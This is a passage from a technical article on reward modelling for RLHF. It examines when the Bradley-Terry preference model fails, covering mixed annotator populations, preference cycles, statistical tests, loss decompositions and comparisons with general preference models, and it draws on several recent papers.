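Telling the logistic curve from the normal curve is much harder, and few teams will need to do it. If A beats B about 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 88.1 percent of the time and the normal curve predicts 89.1 percent. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take about 16,000 votes on each of the three pairs.

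### How a mixed population breaks the formula

Suppose half of annotators score A three points above B, the other half score A one point below B, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The first group chooses A 95 percent of the time and the second 27 percent, so A's pooled win rate is 61 percent. The formula would predict 73 percent from the average gap of one point. The pooled rate is lower because a win probability cannot go above 100 percent, so a three-point gap moves it less than three times as far from 50 percent as a one-point gap does.

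On this pair alone the Bradley-Terry model has no difficulty, since a gap of 0.45 gives 61 percent. The trouble starts with another response, C, that stands to B as B stands to A. The group that likes A then puts it six points above C, and the other group puts it two points below:

| Comparison | Group that prefers A | Group that prefers C | Pooled | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
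| A over B | 95% | 27% | 61% | 56% |
| B over C | 95% | 27% | 61% | 56% |
| A over C | 99.8% | 12% | 56% | 61% |

A beats C less often than it beats B. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, so replacing the logistic curve with another cannot repair the fit. The fitted scores still rank the responses A, B, C, which agrees with the pooled majority on every pair. The errors of about five percentage points add only 0.006 nats to the log loss, which a team comparing reward models would probably overlook.

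Mixing annotators can also push the rate above what a single set of scores predicts. In the earlier example of annotators who noticed different gaps, A beat C 98 percent of the time, while the predicted rate was 89 percent.

### Formal tests and the data they need

Observed log-odds rarely sum to exactly zero even when the model is right, because each win rate varies by chance. With 25 votes on each of the three pairs, a team has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a circle as strong as the one with two-to-one odds. Detecting the milder failure in the 80 percent row above would take about 340 votes per pair. A team can detect smaller failures by combining many sets of responses.

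*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a test for a whole table of comparisons among n items, with k comparisons of each pair. The test estimates how far the table of win probabilities is from the nearest table that Bradley-Terry scores could produce. The smallest departure it can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling either the number of items or the number of comparisons per pair halves it, and a few comparisons per pair are enough if there are many items. Makur and Singh also prove that when the data include every pair, no test can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

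The comparisons must link all the items, directly or through others, and the choice of pairs must not depend on the results. The test also allows "A against B" to differ from "B against A", as when one football team plays at home. A response's position on the screen can have a similar effect. Researchers who keep the two display orders separate may reject the Bradley-Terry model because annotators favour the response they read last, even though the responses themselves fit a single score.

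Ordinary RLHF data meet none of these requirements. If each response in a dataset of 100,000 pairs appears only once, no pair is connected to any other, so there are no sets of three responses to check. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, while RLHF data typically supply N/2. Chatbot Arena has enough comparisons between language models, but a test on those would show whether each language model has a single strength, not whether each response has a single score.

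A suitable dataset would not have to be large. With 100 prompts, four responses to each and 25 votes on each of the six possible pairs, a team would collect 15,000 votes and could check 300 independent conditions. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per human label quoted earlier, the votes would cost between $1,500 and $10,500. Different people should judge the pairs, or the same person should judge them separately, because one person's ranking of all four responses cannot contain a cycle.

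### What cycle rates can show

Counting cycles is simpler than testing the log-odds, and it needs only one vote on each pair. But chance produces many cycles. If annotators voted at random, three responses would form a cycle a quarter of the time. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the three responses are spaced one point apart, single votes form a cycle 13 percent of the time. At two points apart, the rate is 3 percent. A cycle rate is evidence against the model only when it exceeds the rate expected from the fitted scores.

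Jahan and colleagues counted cycles in the choices of language models that judged long answers to questions:

| Judge | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |

The measure excludes cases in which B had already beaten both A and C, because no result between A and C could then complete a cycle. Coin tosses would therefore produce a cycle rate of at least 33 percent. All three judges had far lower rates, which a noisy judge with a single score per answer could also produce. However, each judge answered at temperature zero, which removes most random variation, and the majority of three answers decided each comparison, so some of the cycles probably reflect lasting inconsistencies in how the judge compares particular answers.

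These cycle rates are for models. Jahan and colleagues report none for people, and most of their dataset could not supply a meaningful one. More than 95 percent of its 1.3 million comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" comment is the one that readers scored higher even though it was posted later. Each comment has a single score, so these labels cannot form a cycle whatever readers prefer, and the human cycle rate would be zero because of how the dataset was built.

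Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, show how to distinguish real cycles from chance. They asked seven language models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as which of two jokes is funnier or which of two cities is larger. They repeated every comparison with several wordings and in both orders, then measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C each 73 percent of the time, but A beats C only 65 percent of the time, the shortfall is 8 points.

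Sampling error makes some shortfall likely even for a perfectly consistent judge. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a curve, without assuming its shape, to predict win probabilities from differences in this rate. They then simulated choices from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real ones. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly all combinations of model and task, even when the wording and order were fixed, so no single score could explain the choices, whatever the curve.

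The same procedure would work on human votes, but this result doesn't show how human annotators behave. It does show that the test can fail without a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B was inconsistent about the size of Denver, and 13.8 percent of the sets of three cities that included Denver broke the condition, compared with 5.7 percent on average. Human annotators with patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern when they compare factual answers.

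Chawla and colleagues analysed human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each choice comes from one of several rankings. One ranking, with a weight of 59 percent, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favoured people such as doctors and executives, and a third had the remaining 15 percent. This is direct evidence that a single ranking fitted to people's choices can hide several different ones, but moral dilemmas probably divide people more sharply than choosing between two drafts of an email.

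### How much of the loss no score can remove

A reward model may predict badly because it cannot distinguish two responses, or because no set of scores fits the pooled preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a model's excess log loss (its loss above the lowest possible) into exactly these two parts.

The split relies on the way a reward model works. It first turns a response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Let p be the true pooled preference probability for a pair, q the average of p over all pairs that the representation cannot distinguish from it, and s the model's win probability. Then

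excess loss = average of D(p, q) + average of D(q, s)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting with its second argument when its first is the true distribution. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost in the representation. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the preferences that the representation retains.

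In the circle of three responses, suppose the representation cannot tell A from C. It has to treat them as equal, although C beats A two times in three. Compared with B, they look like one response that wins half the time. Every visible preference is then 50 percent, which equal scores fit perfectly:

| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell A from C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
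| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Distinguishing all three responses only moves the loss from one column to the other.

The researchers calculated both parts on three sets of human data. Jester contains ratings of jokes, Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains choices between chatbot responses. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became richer. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it gives no figure for how much of a typical reward model's loss comes from preferences that no score can fit.

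One person's ratings or ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any real misfit in Jester and Sushi comes from pooling people who differ. MT-Bench is closest to RLHF, but sampling error makes its loss of agreement harder to interpret. When only a few people have judged a pair, the observed win rate will differ from the rate the scores predict, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. A simulation like the one Chawla and colleagues used would show how much of the loss remains after accounting for sampling error.

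The paper also reports that the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, and gives this as a reason not to make representations too rich. That conclusion goes too far, because if a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, a reward model can still produce the same scores as before, and the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. Where the measured total loss rose, the more likely causes are the way the researchers fitted the scores or a richer representation that dropped some of the old distinctions.

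### What training recovers when the model is wrong

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes one case in which the formula holds exactly. If the chosen response to a prompt comes from a "good" source and the rejected one comes independently from a "bad" source, a response's correct score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. Suppose the good source produces A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and the bad source produces them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time. Then A beats B at odds of 6 to 1, B beats C at 6 to 1, and A beats C at 36 to 1, as the cycle-sum condition requires.

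Synthetic datasets often come close to this arrangement, with a strong model writing the chosen responses and a weak one the rejected ones. The arrangement does not hold when someone edits each rejected response to make the chosen one, because the two responses then depend on each other. Pukdee and colleagues treat such editing as a warning sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, although preferences can follow the model even when the responses are not independent.

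When the formula does not fit, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, measured by log loss and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In the circle of three, suppose nobody has compared C with A. The data then show A beating B and B beating C at odds of 2 to 1, so the fitted model gives A an 80 percent chance of beating C, when the true figure is 33 percent. If the dataset had left out A against B instead, the model would have ranked B first, C second and A last, so the top-ranked response here depends only on which pairs were compared.

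Pukdee and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that more comparisons do not remove this kind of error. They trained on preferences that followed the formula and on altered preferences with the same closest Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the average error in the predicted win probabilities:

| Comparisons | Preferences that fit | Preferences that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
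| 2,048 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned scores approached the same values in both cases. Checking only whether training had settled on stable scores would have shown no difference.

A reward model can have poor accuracy even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the test labels. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. An existing Bradley-Terry reward model had supplied the test labels, so a single score per response could explain every label. Accuracy still ranged from 74 percent after training on HH-RLHF to 82 percent after training on UltraFeedback itself. The difference must come from how well the training data and the model suited the test pairs.

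### Do more flexible models predict people better?

Regression models drop the logistic curve but keep the single score. They learn to predict the rating a person would give a response, usually by minimising the squared error, and the response with the higher predicted rating counts as the preferred one. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset suits a comparison with Bradley-Terry models because it adds direct preferences to responses that already had ratings. Such a comparison tests the training method and the curve but not the single score, because neither kind of model can represent a cycle. In one test against held-out human labels, described in the previous section, regression models trained on HelpSteer2 ratings were no better than Bradley-Terry models at finding pairs on which annotators disagree.

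Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the single score instead. Their general preference model gives each response a list of numbers. In its simplest form, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and the log-odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If the second number is 1 for every response, this reduces to a₁ − b₁, the ordinary reward gap. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, each beats the next at the same rate, and a radius of about 0.9 gives the two-to-one odds. The model processes each response once, whereas models that read two responses together need a separate run for every pair.

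To test this ability, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used a different quality to decide each comparison, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness and C beat A on helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100 percent of these choices, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted 50 percent on one set of cycles and about 62 percent on the other three. No ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62 percent is close to the best possible for a single score, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. The experiment shows that the general model can learn cycles, but these cycles were artificial, so it doesn't show that people's choices contain them.

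On RewardBench, the general model scored up to 7.4 points higher than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, later retrained both on the same collection of preferences and tested them on RewardBench 2. They added a hybrid whose log-odds are an ordinary reward gap plus a cyclic term. The ranges in the table cover versions with different numbers of outputs per response:

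| Base model and benchmark | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 74.9% | 80.3% to 82.3% | Not in this comparison |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.4% to 91.9% | Not in this comparison |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 55.3% to 56.4% | 57.1% to 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.7% to 70.1% | 70.7% to 71.0% |

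The general model's advantage disappears on the newer benchmark. The hybrid keeps a lead of one or two points, but each average has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The differences between models are somewhat more precise than that, because every model was tested on the same prompts. But small changes to the hybrid's design moved its average by up to 1.1 points, and two of the simplified versions built on Llama scored higher than the full Llama hybrid. The hybrid's lead in the "Ties" category, which Huang and colleagues present as support for their approach, is a single prompt out of 102 on both base models.

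Both benchmarks have settled answers, which a single score can represent perfectly by giving correct responses the highest values. The ability to represent circular preferences therefore does not explain the gains on either one. The additional outputs may instead have made training easier.

Zhang and colleagues also used each reward model to train language models, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare their responses with reference responses. After three rounds of training, the general preference model gave a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, but it also led to longer responses. After adjusting for length, Bradley-Terry had the higher win rate in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

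Jahan and colleagues provide a rare comparison, on held-out human choices, between a single-score model and judges that can form cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They trained a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' scores for nine qualities, including coherence and completeness. This is in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the nine scores. It predicted 68.3 percent of choices correctly. The three language model judges, which read both answers together, predicted 68.3 to 69.4 percent, so the ability to form cycles brought no clear benefit. But about 70 percent of these choices came from comment scores, which favour a single-score model, and the judges had not trained on the data. A fairer test would train a Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model on the same human votes, then compare their log loss on new votes among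 three or more responses to each prompt.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. Their argument makes the full Bradley-Terry model less important, because any increasing function of the true reward preserves the ranking, even one that makes every win probability wrong. An ordinary binary classifier can also produce scores that rank responses correctly, so they see the Bradley-Terry formula as one option among several.

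This is a good defence against an error in the curve for a developer who only keeps the best of several responses. The mixed population described above is also a favourable case, because the fitted scores give win rates that are each off by about five points but still rank the responses as the majority does.

The argument is weaker when a single score cannot represent the preferences. If the preferences form a cycle, no order is correct, and the fitted order depends on which pairs the dataset includes. Even without a cycle, modest departures from the model can change a ranking. Makur and Singh prove that a departure on the order of 1/√n is enough to make the Bradley-Terry ranking of n items differ from a ranking by average win rate.

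Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, as well as their order, because it raises the average reward over many responses. Suppose one language model always writes responses worth 1 point, while a second writes responses worth 3 points half the time and 0 points otherwise. The second model has the higher average, 1.5 points. A reward model that gives the 1-point, 3-point and 0-point responses scores of 1, 1.2 and 0 ranks them correctly, but it gives the second model an average of 0.6, so training would favour the first.
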